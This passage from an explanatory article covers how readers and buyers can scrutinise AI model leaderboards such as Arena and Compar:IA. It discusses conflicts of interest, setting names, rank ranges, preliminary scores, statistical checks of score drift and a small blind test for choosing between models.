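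Public funding also creates conflicts of interest. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may prefer a ranking method that favors them. When Mistral, a French company, does well on Compar:IA, the votes may only reflect good French, but the French government, which runs the site, has an interest in the result. Rules on disclosure and outside audits therefore matter for publicly funded leaderboards too.

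### What a reader can check today

Until operators adopt stricter rules, readers can do some of the checking themselves. When they see a headline that a new model is number one on Arena, they can start by checking the exact name of the entry. Many names end in a setting such as "high" or "max", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. In September 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its text board at the "high" setting and to its web development board at "max". A customer who uses a faster, cheaper setting gets different answers from those that voters saw.

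The company running the model can also matter. Arena had scored two Cosmos3 image models using versions hosted by the company fal.ai. In August 2026, it replaced those scores with scores for the versions on the models' native service.

If Arena gives a new model a rank range of 1 to 3, the model may share first place with one or two others, even if a headline names it the sole leader. A "preliminary" label means the score may still change. It usually also means Arena tested the model privately, so the provider could have chosen among several variants.

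Readers can then switch style control on and off and view the ranking for their kind of work. A model that leads every version of the list is a safer choice than one that leads only the general ranking without style control. The smaller rankings have wider margins of error, so a drop from first to fourth in one of them may mean little.

Arena also publishes the full history of its leaderboards as a free dataset, so a researcher could compare the launch scores of 40 privately tested models with their scores three months later. If each model had 3,000 votes at launch and gained 9,000 more, chance would typically move its score by 5 or 6 points, but the average change across all 40 would have a standard error below 1 point. An average fall of 3 points would therefore probably be too large to attribute to chance alone. The researcher would also need a comparison group of models that had skipped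 private testing, because the whole scale can drift as models join and leave.

A reader with some programming skill can use LMArena's ranking code and the released votes to recalculate a ranking under different assumptions, such as excluding battles against one company's models. No public data show how many private variants a provider tested for a given launch, or whether the provider pays Arena.

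A buyer can avoid many of these problems with a small blind test. The buyer runs 50 recent office tasks through two models, and a colleague hides the models' names. The people who did the original work then choose the better result for each task. If one model wins 35 of the 50, its true win rate is probably between 56% and 81%, which is enough to choose it. If it wins 28, the test hasn't shown which model is better, and the buyer can reasonably take the cheaper one.
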